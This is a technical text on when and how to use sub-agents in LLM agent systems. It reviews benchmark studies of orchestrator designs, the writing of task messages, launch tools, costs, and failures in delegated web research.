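In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that did use tools. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. An earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the detailed results. The table shows the change in score for the design with an orchestrator and sub-agents, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

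| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, one sub-agent could study news and regulation, another could study company filings, and a third could study a company's operations, with little need to know what the others were doing. In Minecraft, each move depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. The multi-agent system assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took a single lookup, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

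Kim and colleagues found that a single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether more agents would help. When a single agent scored above about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This rule correctly predicted the effect in 94% of the test cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. They call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. A score below 45% isn't enough to justify delegation, as the web-browsing and command-line results show.

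On web browsing, the task that matters most for search agents, the score barely changed. A design in which agents discussed their findings directly with one another raised the score by 9.2%. When agents worked separately and the system only joined their outputs, the score fell by 35%. When several agents search, something therefore has to compare what they find.

It isn't clear how equal the budgets were. The earlier version describes equal step limits in one place and equal total tokens in another, but also reports that the multi-agent designs used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. If they did, their losses are more striking, but the extra tokens may also explain part of the gain in finance.

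### Smaller models gain more

Żywot and colleagues found a case where delegation both improved accuracy and saved tokens. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, either call tools itself or delegate web searching, coding and file reading to sub-agents. With reasoning on, delegation raised its GAIA score only from 21.8% to 23.0%, which matched the score of a 32-billion-parameter model using tools directly. The gains were larger on AIME, a mathematics competition (40.0% to 55.0%), and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (45.5% to 58.6%).

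The single agent with reasoning used about 19,500 tokens per question, while the delegating systems used 9,100 to 11,700. But the delegating systems also had a structured memory that replaced the growing conversation history with a short summary at each step, whereas the single agent kept rereading its full history. Żywot and colleagues credit the memory with holding down token use, and it could also account for some of the accuracy. A developer could give a single agent the same kind of summary, as WebGPT's harness did in 2021.

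The test most like the five books is *MARCA*, by Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026). It has 52 questions that ask for lists, such as all the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes, and a checklist of the facts that each answer should contain. In the direct set-up, the model searched and read pages itself for up to 40 rounds of tool calls. In the orchestrated set-up, it could only delegate, and the sub-agents did the searching and reading. Fourteen models answered every question three times in each set-up, in English and in Portuguese. These are some of the English scores:

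| Model | Direct | Orchestrated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.9% | 83.0% |
| Sabiá-4 | 74.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.0% | 71.9% |

In English, delegation raised the scores of 12 of the 14 models, and the average gain across all 14 was 3.6 points. In Portuguese, it helped 10 models, and the average gain was 3.0 points. Weaker models benefited most. The five that scored above 80% in the direct English set-up gained an average of 0.3 points, while the other nine gained 5.4. Almeida and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to keep track of many items in one context, while a strong model such as GPT-4.1 may lose more through miscommunication than it gains from delegating.

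This fits what Kim and colleagues found about capable models, but MARCA did not equalise token use between the two set-ups, and each sub-agent also had a fresh context to fill. Some of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.2's gain of 4.4 points is smaller than the 6.2-point standard deviation of its direct score across the three runs.

### Anthropic's current advice

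Since 2025, Anthropic has become more cautious about sub-agents. In *Building multi-agent systems*, it recommends starting with the simplest approach that works. It describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then found that a better prompt for one agent did equally well.

When a developer splits a job, Anthropic recommends dividing it by the context each part needs, not by the type of work. One agent should write a software feature and its tests, because the tests depend on decisions made while writing the feature. In an experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing code, the sub-agents used more tokens for coordination than for the work itself. Separate agents can research Asian and European markets, because the two tasks need no shared context. Checking also suits a sub-agent, because it requires only the finished work and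 the criteria. The main weakness of a checker is that it may run one or two tests and approve everything when they pass.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published on October 22, goes further and advises companies on moving work from sub-agents back into the main agent. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), many companies had built systems that looked like their organisation charts, with separate sub-agents for invoices, shipping and returns. Details were lost at every hand-off, different teams built overlapping sub-agents, and each team tested only its own part. Anthropic's alternative is a single agent that finds its tools through tool search and loads skills, which are written instructions for a type of task, when it needs them. This often worked better than either a team of sub-agents or one enormous prompt, and was usually cheaper and faster.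 One customer measured roughly twice the speed of its multi-agent system. These are reports from unnamed customers' projects, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled test.

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 suggest that many agents are still useful for some jobs. In one approach, separate agents looked for security flaws in assigned parts of 15 open-source projects. In the other, 45 agents chose where to search, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw. The coordinating agents found 266 using 27 million, or about 100,000 per flaw.

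The comparison overstates the advantage of coordination, though, because Anthropic had confined the separate agents to the core code, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

In these searches, when one agent missed a flaw, it did not harm another agent's work. Agents did much worse when they had to build a game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents made hundreds of conflicting changes to the shared code and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents largely avoided conflicts by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

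### The decision for the five books

A developer can settle the question in four steps:

1. **Run one agent first.** Single agents with web search answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly in the study that supplied the five books. That is well above Kim and colleagues' 45%, so sub-agents are unlikely to help much.
2. **Read the failures.** If the agent gives only 1954 for The Lord of the Rings, it needs a clearer rule about multi-volume works. A sub-agent with the same unclear rule would make the same mistake.
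3. **Check the size.** At two pages per book and 2,500 tokens per page, the agent reads about 25,000 tokens, which fits easily into its context.
4. **Compare the cost.** With caching, one agent's reading costs the equivalent of 36,250 tokens, and five sub-agents' reading costs 26,250. If each sub-agent opens just one extra page, the total rises to 41,250.

There is no good reason to delegate the five dates, although it would be easy because they don't depend on one another. One agent should write the five `search` calls in a single output and then open the pages it needs. If one date proves difficult, perhaps because library catalogues disagree about the first edition of The Book Thief, the agent could give only that book to a sub-agent.

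With 500 books, however, the orchestrator should launch sub-agents because the pages won't fit in its context. At 5,000 tokens per book, the pages total 2.5 million tokens, and a 200,000-token context holds at most 40 books. The orchestrator could launch 25 sub-agents with 20 books each, each reading about 100,000 tokens. Launching one sub-agent per book would also work, but would require 500 base prompts and 500 return messages.

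## Writing the sub-agent's task

The main argument of a launch call is the task message, a prompt that the orchestrator writes during a run. Developers can test the base prompt before release, but usually nobody checks a task message before the sub-agent starts work.

### The launch tool and its arguments

The `call_subagent` tool in the base prompt for the five books takes one argument, the task. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the launch call has four parts: an instruction, context, a model and a set of tools. At each step, the orchestrator either calls `delegate_task` or gives the final answer. It can't search or run code itself.

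Suppose the orchestrator has found two different years for The Book Thief. In AOrchestra's format, its call might look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "delegate_task",
  "reasoning": "Two pages give different years for The Book Thief.",
  "params": {
    "task_instruction": "Find the year in which the novel The Book Thief first came out in any country.",
    "context": "A US bookshop gives 2006. A library catalogue gives 2005.",
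    "model": "model_1",
    "tools": ["GoogleSearchAction", "ExtractUrlContentAction"]
  }
}
```

The harness puts `task_instruction` and `context` into a prewritten prompt, runs it on the chosen model and gives the sub-agent only the tools listed in `tools`. The sub-agent doesn't see the `reasoning` field. The `tools` argument exists only in the version for the GAIA questions, so the orchestrator doesn't choose tools in the versions for coding tasks.

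Ruan and colleagues describe the sub-agent as working only from the instruction and the context, but their prompt template for GAIA also includes the user's original question, which the harness copies word for word. This simple safeguard lets the sub-agent see what the user asked even if the orchestrator rephrases the question badly.

Claude Code's `Agent` tool relies more on instructions written in advance. The developer or user defines types of sub-agent in files, each with a description, a system prompt and optionally a list of tools and a model. The orchestrator reads the descriptions, picks a type and writes the task. According to Anthropic, it can also choose a model and, in recent versions, an effort level for each launch. When it launches the built-in `Explore` type, which searches code without changing it, it sets the thoroughness to "quick", "medium" or "very thorough".

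| | `call_subagent` | `delegate_task` | `Agent` in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One text | An instruction and a context | One text |
| Standing instructions | The same for every sub-agent | One template per benchmark | Different for each type |
| Tools | Always `search` and `open_url` | The orchestrator's choice on GAIA | Usually fixed by the type |
| Model | The developer's choice | The orchestrator's choice | The type's default or the orchestrator's choice |

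If the tool for launching sub-agents takes a single argument, the orchestrator can get little wrong except the task itself. Defining sub-agent types lets a developer write and test the standing instructions in advance, but the types' descriptions take up space in the orchestrator's context. Claude Code shows a warning when the descriptions of custom types total more than 15,000 tokens. One type of sub-agent is enough for the five books.

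### Fresh, copied and resumed contexts

Most sub-agents start with a fresh context that contains the task and, in Claude Code, basic details such as the current folder. A fresh context uses few tokens and has no irrelevant text, but the sub-agent lacks any background the orchestrator left out of the task.

A fork starts with a copy of the parent's context. This suits a task that depends on many earlier decisions, which the parent would struggle to summarise. The copy also includes any irrelevant pages and mistaken assumptions, so a fork is a poor choice for an independent check.

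Forks also process more text than fresh sub-agents. Suppose the orchestrator's context holds 40,000 tokens and it launches five forks that run for six steps each (invented figures). The forks reread the copied text 30 times, or 1.2 million tokens in total. With cached text billed at a tenth of the normal rate, this costs as much as 120,000 ordinary tokens. Five fresh sub-agents with 300-token task messages would reread only 9,000 tokens of instructions over the same number of steps. A fork in Claude Code keeps its parent's system prompt and exact set of tools, so its context can begin with the same text and use the same cache.

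The orchestrator can also resume an earlier sub-agent by sending it another message. The base prompt in *MS-Eval* recommends this when the sub-agent has relevant context or the new task continues its earlier work. If a sub-agent has read three pages about *The Book Thief* and the orchestrator then wants the date of the American edition, the resumed sub-agent doesn't have to read those pages again. But any misunderstanding from the earlier task remains in its context.

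Ruan and colleagues tested how much of the orchestrator's context a sub-agent should receive. On 50 GAIA questions, they kept the sub-agent's model, tools and system prompt the same and changed only the `context` argument. They report scores of 86% with no context, 84% with the orchestrator's full context, and 96% with a selection the orchestrator wrote.

These averages don't match the paper's scores by difficulty level, which are consistent with 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The selected context did best by either set of figures, but only by four to six questions out of 50. This is weak evidence, though it agrees with the practical argument for telling the sub-agent only what it needs.

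### Tools, models and further launches

A sub-agent that looks up publication dates needs `search` and `open_url`, but no tools that send messages or change files. If the orchestrator picks the tools for each launch, as in AOrchestra, it can fit them to the task, but it can also leave out one that the sub-agent turns out to need.

Claude Code removes some tools from every ordinary sub-agent, including the one for asking the user a question, so the orchestrator has to settle any ambiguity before it delegates. If it isn't clear whether the user wants the date of the first edition of The Book Thief or of the first American edition, the orchestrator should ask the user or have the sub-agent find both dates.

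Letting the orchestrator choose each sub-agent's model did not work especially well in AOrchestra. When every sub-agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the system scored 80.0% on GAIA at an average cost of $0.79 per question. When the orchestrator could choose among several models, it scored 72.1% at $0.70. Another model then rewrote the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds, based on earlier results, which raised the score to 75.2% and cut the cost to $0.57. Using DeepSeek V3.2 for every sub-agent scored 67.9% at $0.14. A developer with similar tasks can therefore start by running all the sub-agents on one model, and testing this with models at different prices.

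In Claude Code, a sub-agent runs on its parent's model unless the launch call or the sub-agent's definition specifies a different one. The same rule applies to nested sub-agents, so if an orchestrator on Opus launches a reviewer on the smaller model Haiku, any helpers the reviewer launches run on Haiku by default.

Letting sub-agents launch others helps when one of them finds that its part of the task is still too large, but it also multiplies costs. If each agent launches five more, two levels give 5 + 25 = 30 sub-agents and three give 155. Claude Code sets a depth limit. *MS-Eval* gives no sub-agent the launch tools, and a sub-agent with one book to look up doesn't need them.

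How many sub-agents can usefully run at once depends on whether their tasks are independent. The human-written reference plans for the tasks in *MS-Eval* use an average of 8.6 sub-agents for jobs that only involve gathering information and 2.3 for jobs that only involve writing or editing. Two sub-agents that write the same file can overwrite each other's work, so one task in the benchmark requires a single writer for each file.

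Sub-agents save time only if the orchestrator launches them in parallel. In one *MS-Eval* task, GLM-5.3 had several sub-agents read course information in parallel and others produce the files. It finished in 23 steps, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group, compared with 36 when it worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol launched four sub-agents one after another for the same task and took 63 steps, compared with 25 alone.

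### What the task message should contain

Anthropic's article about its research system describes a lead agent that at first wrote task messages that were too short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The sub-agents couldn't see what the others were doing, so only the lead agent could have divided the subject among them.

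In its published prompts, Anthropic instructs the lead agent to give each sub-agent one main objective, the background to the user's question, the questions to answer, suggested sources, the tools to use, the limits of the task and the form of the answer. It instructs the sub-agent to plan first and set itself a budget of tool calls, under five for a simple task. The lead agent therefore doesn't have to repeat general search advice in every message.

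*MS-Eval*'s base prompt contains a similar list and requires each message to be self-contained. For example, in a reference plan for surveying five papers, the orchestrator first makes a table with each paper's identifier and title, then writes one message per paper. The plan forbids messages that refer only to "paper row 3", because the sub-agent can't see the table. Similarly, a sub-agent that can't see the list can't tell that "the next book on the list" means *Katabasis*.

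The message should also separate facts from the orchestrator's assumptions. Ruan and colleagues publish the launch calls for a GAIA question about how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand.

In the first call, the orchestrator suggested a range of museum catalogue numbers from memory and guessed that the animals were ceramic figures from the Tang dynasty. The sub-agent reported that the numbers belonged to unrelated drawings. In the second call, the orchestrator ruled out those numbers and gave a better lead, but still described the figures as probably Tang. In the third, it correctly described them as jade figures from the Qing dynasty.

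The orchestrator reached the right answer, 11, after ten attempts at a cost of $3.06. It had marked its catalogue numbers as examples and its date as "likely", which left the sub-agent free to reject them. If it had written "the Tang figures numbered 784 to 795" instead, a sub-agent could easily have counted hands in the wrong pictures. In later calls, the orchestrator also passed on useful partial findings, such as a report that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves.

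A poor message for The Book Thief might be:

```
Check the publication date of The Book Thief (2006).
```

The message presents an unconfirmed year as fact. It doesn't mention the conflicting date or explain which edition counts. The word "check" could also suggest that a simple "yes" is enough.

A better message takes about 200 words. The user's wording and the earlier findings are invented here, and the capital letters stand for real addresses:

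```
GOAL: Find the year in which the novel The Book Thief, by Markus
Zusak, first came out in any country.

The user asked, "What are the release years of these five books?" This book is the only one of the five you need to look up.

FOUND SO FAR: A US bookshop gives 2006 (ADDRESS 1). A library
catalogue gives 2005 (ADDRESS 2).

ASSUMED, NOT CHECKED: 2005 is the first Australian edition and
2006 is the first American one.

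The places to look are the Australian publisher's page and the National Library of Australia's catalogue, because a bookshop may give only the date of the edition it sells.

LIMITS: Use at most six searches and page openings in total. If
the sources still disagree, stop and report both years.

ANSWER: Give the year, the address of the page that supports it
and the sentence or catalogue entry that states it. Then give the
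year of the first American edition if it is different. If you
cannot confirm a year, write "not confirmed" and list what you
found.
```

The user's exact words let the sub-agent notice if the goal doesn't match the request. The two addresses save it from repeating earlier searches, and it can test the assumption. The whole message is much shorter than an average web page, so leaving parts out would save very few tokens.

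This message runs over several lines, so the developer would have to add an end marker to the plain-text `call_subagent` command or switch to an API's JSON calls.

### A prompt without a typed contract

A schema can limit the form of a task message but not its meaning. In their paper on *SemaClaw*, an open-source framework for personal agents, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast the typed schemas of ordinary tools with the prompt that connects an orchestrator to its sub-agents. The prompt is flexible and people can read it, but whether the task is correct depends on how well the orchestrator writes it "rather than on a typed contract". This is a design observation, and they report no experiment to support it.

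AOrchestra's four arguments only partly solve the problem. The harness can check that the model and tools exist, but `task_instruction` accepts any text, including "Check the publication date of The Book Thief (2006)."

A developer can also make the parts of a good message required arguments, such as `goal`, `user_words`, `found`, `assumed`, `limits` and `answer_format`. The harness can then confirm that `user_words` appears in the user's request and that every address in `found` appears in an earlier tool result. It should accept an empty list for `found` and `assumed` so that the model doesn't have to invent entries. These checks can't detect a goal that is clearly written but wrong.

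In SemaClaw, a model first writes a graph of tasks that shows which ones depend on others. Each task is still a prompt, but an ordinary program runs them in dependency order. A developer can inspect the graph before anything runs and, after a failure, see which task broke and which ones were waiting for it.

### Results from AOrchestra and MS-Eval

Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and on samples from two coding benchmarks. The orchestrator could make up to 10 attempts, and each sub-agent had up to 50 steps. The single agents they compared it with had up to 500 steps. These are the scores when every agent used Gemini 3 Flash:

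| System | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 49.1% | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| OpenHands | 66.1% | 31.4% | 48.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 58.2% | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| AOrchestra | 80.0% | 52.9% | 82.0% |

The gains are large, but AOrchestra cost about 11 times as much per GAIA question as ReAct ($0.79 against $0.07). Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain the gains. When Ruan and colleagues gave ReAct three attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was correct, ReAct scored 66.1%, well below AOrchestra's score from a single run.

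However, AOrchestra differs from ReAct in more than its launch calls. After each sub-agent finishes, another model reviews its trace and summarises it for the orchestrator. Of the 132 questions that AOrchestra answered correctly, 34 took more than five attempts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reviewing a failure and writing a better task for the next attempt, which a developer could also try with a single agent.

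Models can learn to write tasks for sub-agents. With the small model Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator and Gemini 3 Flash as the sub-agents, AOrchestra scored 57.0% on GAIA. After Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 orchestration examples, the score rose to 68.5%. The trained model also made 56% more attempts, and the average cost rose from $0.36 to $0.68.

*MS-Eval*, from October 2026, tests whether orchestrators delegate the right work. It has 166 office tasks, such as managing courses, analysing company data and preparing surveys of research papers. People judged that 77 of the tasks did not need sub-agents. For the other 89, they decided which sub-agents were needed and when.

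The researchers compared four set-ups with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The first had general sub-agents for planning, exploring and editing. The second replaced the explorer and editor with six specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report writer. The third required the orchestrator to consult the planning sub-agent first. The fourth gave the orchestrator the human-written reference plan.

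*MS-Eval* expresses costs as an index, *U* = *s* / (*s* + *m*), where *s* is the cost for a single agent and *m* is the cost with sub-agents available. The cost ratio *m* / *s* is therefore (1 − *U*) / *U*. With the reference plan, *U* was 0.236, so the system cost 0.764 / 0.236 = 3.2 times as much as a single agent. The table converts the other indices the same way. The indices cover only tasks on which the orchestrator delegated, and those for steps and costs cover only the delegated tasks that it solved.

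| Set-up | Missed a needed delegation | Delegated needlessly | Success relative to one agent | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sub-agents | 52.8% | 9.0% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Specialists | 16.8% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| Compulsory planning | 15.7% | 61.0% | 0.92 | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| Reference plan | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3.2 |

Even with the reference plan, the system solved no more tasks than a single agent. It needed 13% fewer steps but cost more than three times as much. The plans were written to allow parallel work and keep the orchestrator's context short, so they may not be the cheapest or most reliable way to do each task.

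The researchers then tested eight models with the specialist sub-agents. The last column shows the change in the success rate on all 166 tasks, compared with the same model working alone.

| Model | Missed a needed delegation | Delegated needlessly | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | +10.2 points |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | +4.2 |
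| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −21.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on almost every task, solved far fewer tasks and cost $4.20 more per task. Kimi K3 was the only model whose costs fell, by $0.40 per task. It skipped half of the delegations in the reference plans, so its success did not come from following those plans closely.

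Some of the improvement did not come from using sub-agents. In 625 of the 1,328 comparisons, the set-up with sub-agents did better in some way, such as solving a task that the single agent failed or solving it in fewer steps. In 305 of these, the orchestrator never launched a sub-agent. The orchestrator's base prompt differed from the single agent's, and two runs of the same model can also differ by chance. Kimi K3 may have had a further advantage because *MS-Eval* runs every model in Kimi Code, a harness from K3's developer.

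### Launching sub-agents from code

With 500 books, an orchestrator that writes every call itself has to produce 500 task messages. At 200 tokens each, that is 100,000 tokens of almost identical text. It can instead write one template and a short program:

```python
TASK = """Find the year in which {title}, by {author}, first came
out in any country. Give the year and the address of the page that
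states it. If you cannot confirm a year, write "not confirmed"."""
```

answers = {}
for title, author in books:
    task = TASK.format(title=title, author=author)
    answers[title] = call_subagent(task)

print([t for t in answers if "not confirmed" in answers[t]])
```

The loop guarantees that no book is skipped and that every sub-agent gets the same instructions, but this also means that a mistake in the template affects every book. The answers stay in the variable `answers`, so only the list of unconfirmed titles enters the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator no longer has to read 500 return messages, which was one objection to using a separate sub-agent for each book.

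*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies the same idea to very long inputs. The harness stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length and a short extract. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and calls another model on any number of the pieces. It then receives a shortened version of the code's output and writes more code.

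The tests used GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the sub-agent calls. Each BrowseComp-Plus question comes with 1,000 documents, a few of which contain the answer. OOLONG questions depend on nearly every line of a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs questions depend on nearly every pair of lines.

| System | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
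| Code without calls to another model | 88.0% | 36.0% | 43.9% |
| Code with calls to another model | 91.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Code with up to three levels of calls | 92.0% | 58.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context. Code fixed most of that problem without sub-agents. Calls to another model mattered much more on the OOLONG tests, which required interpreting every line. Looking up 500 books resembles those tests because each book needs its own work.

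Deeper levels of calls were riskier for a model that made more programming mistakes. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48.0% with one level to 32.0% with three, though its BrowseComp-Plus score rose. The model often wrote code with syntax errors, and the agents it called at deeper levels made the same kind of error.

Costs also varied widely. The median run was cheaper than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but the average cost was higher because some runs kept launching calls without finding an answer. Zhang and colleagues list runaway costs as an unsolved risk. The harness should therefore count the launches itself and refuse any above a fixed number.

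Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, compared launching sub-agents from code with launching them through an ordinary tool. They trained the same small model each way on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model's skills carried over best when it launched sub-agents from code. With the ordinary tool, it had learned habits that failed on longer inputs, such as giving sub-agents fixed portions of the text and writing out long lists itself.

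RLM-27B, a model trained for this way of working, beat the same model without that training by an average of 26.9% on a set of long-document tasks and used about half as many tokens. In most of these tests, the model already has the text and only needs to divide it up. A web-research agent also has to find the text, so the gains may not fully carry over.

In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) gave the model control of the main loop as well. Each model output is a program that determines what the model sees next and whether it runs again. The harness runs the program but imposes no loop of its own. The model can discard a long page after reading it once or pass each file in a folder to a separate sub-agent.

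With GPT-5.4 at medium effort, this system used 51 million tokens on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Lite, compared with 156 million for OpenAI's Codex. It solved 171 of the 300 tasks, one fewer than Codex. On AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps, it scored 42.1%, well below Codex's 63.2%. GPT-5.4 had no training in the unusual programming language that the system requires, which may explain some of its lower scores.

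The savings came from managing the context, because the agents almost never delegated. O'Connor found two attempts to delegate in the benchmark runs, and both probably did harm. When he assigned small games that required several agents, GPT-5.4 wrote valid programs for agents running at the same time in only 9 of 24 trials, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 22 of 24.

Claude Code is more restrictive with its scripted workflows for large numbers of agents. Anthropic removes the workflow tool from ordinary sub-agents, so a sub-agent working on one book can't start its own workflow.

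Whoever writes the program, the easiest way to guard against a bad template is to try it on a few items first. For the 500 books, the orchestrator can run the loop on The Lord of the Rings, The Book Thief and Katabasis. The template above asks for a single year, so the sub-agent would probably return only 1954 for The Lord of the Rings. The orchestrator could then add a rule about books in several volumes before launching sub-agents for the other 497.

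## Getting results and failures back from sub-agents

The orchestrator usually sees only a sub-agent's return message. If a sub-agent reads that The Book Thief came out in Australia in 2005 but returns only "2006", the American date, the orchestrator can't tell that 2005 was also a candidate.

*Lost in Delegation*, the November 2026 study that supplied the five books, measured how this affects accuracy in web research.

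### Four ways to look up the same facts

Stojanovska and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The answer to each question was one or more facts of the same kind, which a model could look up separately.

| Facts | Items per question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release years of books | 5 | 2014–2019 | 2026 |
| Ages of Nobel laureates at the award | 1–3 | 2014–2019 | 2025–2026 |
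| GDP growth rates of countries | 4 | 2019 | 2025 |
| Launch years of products | 4 | 2021 | 2026 |

Each question's score was the share of its items the model got right. A growth rate counted as right if it was within 0.1 percentage points of the World Bank's figure.

Each model ran without tools, as a single agent with search, and as an orchestrator with either forced or optional delegation. The orchestrator had to give every item to a sub-agent when delegation was forced, but could answer from memory when delegation was optional and it knew the answer. It had no search tools in either version, and its sub-agents ran on the same model.

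Each base prompt was one short paragraph. The orchestrator's prompt told it to break the problem into self-contained parts, pass them to a sub-agent that "specializes in answering factual questions," and combine the answers. The sub-agent's prompt told it to use its tools "judiciously" and only when unsure.

For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages, divided among the books in any way. The orchestrator could make 10 sub-agent calls, each with 2 searches and 3 page openings. The sub-agents could therefore make up to 20 searches in total, but each could make only two, even for a difficult book.

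### Recent facts suffered most

| Set-up | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Optional delegation did worse than the single agent in 22 of the 32 combinations of model, type of fact and period, better in 7 and equally well in 3. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21, better in 10 and equally well in 1.

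The averages hide large differences between models. These are some of the scores after the cutoff:

| Model | Books: single | Books: optional | Books: forced | GDP: single | GDP: optional | GDP: forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 80% | 81% | 68% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 52% | 60% | 89% | 43% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 60% | 62% | 77% | 70% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 56% | 65% | 39% | 39% | 44% |

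Forced delegation lowered scores by an average of 10.5 points across recent books, laureates and growth rates. Much of that loss came from GPT-5, and without it the average loss was 4.2 points.

Delegation helped in some cases. Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight conditions and gained up to 25 points on recent products. Claude's score on older products rose from 73% to 89%.

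When orchestrators could choose whether to delegate, they answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For the novel The Room on Rue Amélie, gpt-oss-120b gave the wrong author and the wrong year, 2021, from memory. When it had to delegate, it got the correct year, 2018.

### What went wrong between the agents

Orchestrators often changed the question when passing it to a sub-agent. The test questions listed titles without saying they were books, so models relied on memory to decide what the titles referred to. Asked about The Night We Met, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 had a sub-agent look up the song of that name by the band Lord Huron. The sub-agent correctly returned 2015, the year the song came out.

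When GPT-5 was forced to delegate, it specified a type of work in up to 98% of its first task messages about older books. The type it specified was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for recent ones. When it worked as a single agent, the type it specified in its own search queries was right 91% of the time for older books and 63% of the time for recent ones. A single agent also sees the search results that contradict its guess, and it still has the user's question in its context.

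A sub-agent has only the task message. For The Calamity Club, another 2026 novel, GPT-5's task message requested the year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The novel appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that answer on to the user.

Some searches also repeated earlier ones. For example, gpt-oss-120b followed "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". Among 5,577 pairs of consecutive searches for the same item, 9% were the same search in different words. The rate was 7% for single agents and 11% with delegation, mostly because GPT-5's rose from 8% to 19%. If a sub-agent is allowed only two searches, one repeat uses half of them. The count covers only repeats within one sub-agent's run, so it leaves out repeats by different sub-agents.

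Less often, an orchestrator put several items into one task. One sub-agent had to find the years of five books with two searches. This was most common with gpt-oss-120b under optional delegation, where 4.5% of its tasks combined several items.

Refused pages were a larger problem. Sites refused between 13% and 20% of attempts to open a page, returning a 403 error. On items where this happened, single agents still answered 73% correctly, compared with 54% when delegation was forced and 52% when it was optional.

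In one case, the orchestrator told a sub-agent to get a growth rate from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The sub-agent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. A single agent would have seen the error and could have tried another site.

The comparison doesn't prove that hidden errors caused the whole gap. The set-ups ran into refused pages on different items, some of which may have been harder. But the gap on these items, about 20 points, is much wider than the overall gap between the set-ups.

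Orchestrators sent tasks out again after they already had the right answer, for 6.4% of correct answers before the cutoff and 8.8% after it. The rates for all answers were almost the same, at 6.6% and 8.6%, so an orchestrator was no more likely to repeat a task when the answer was wrong. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks about older growth rates.

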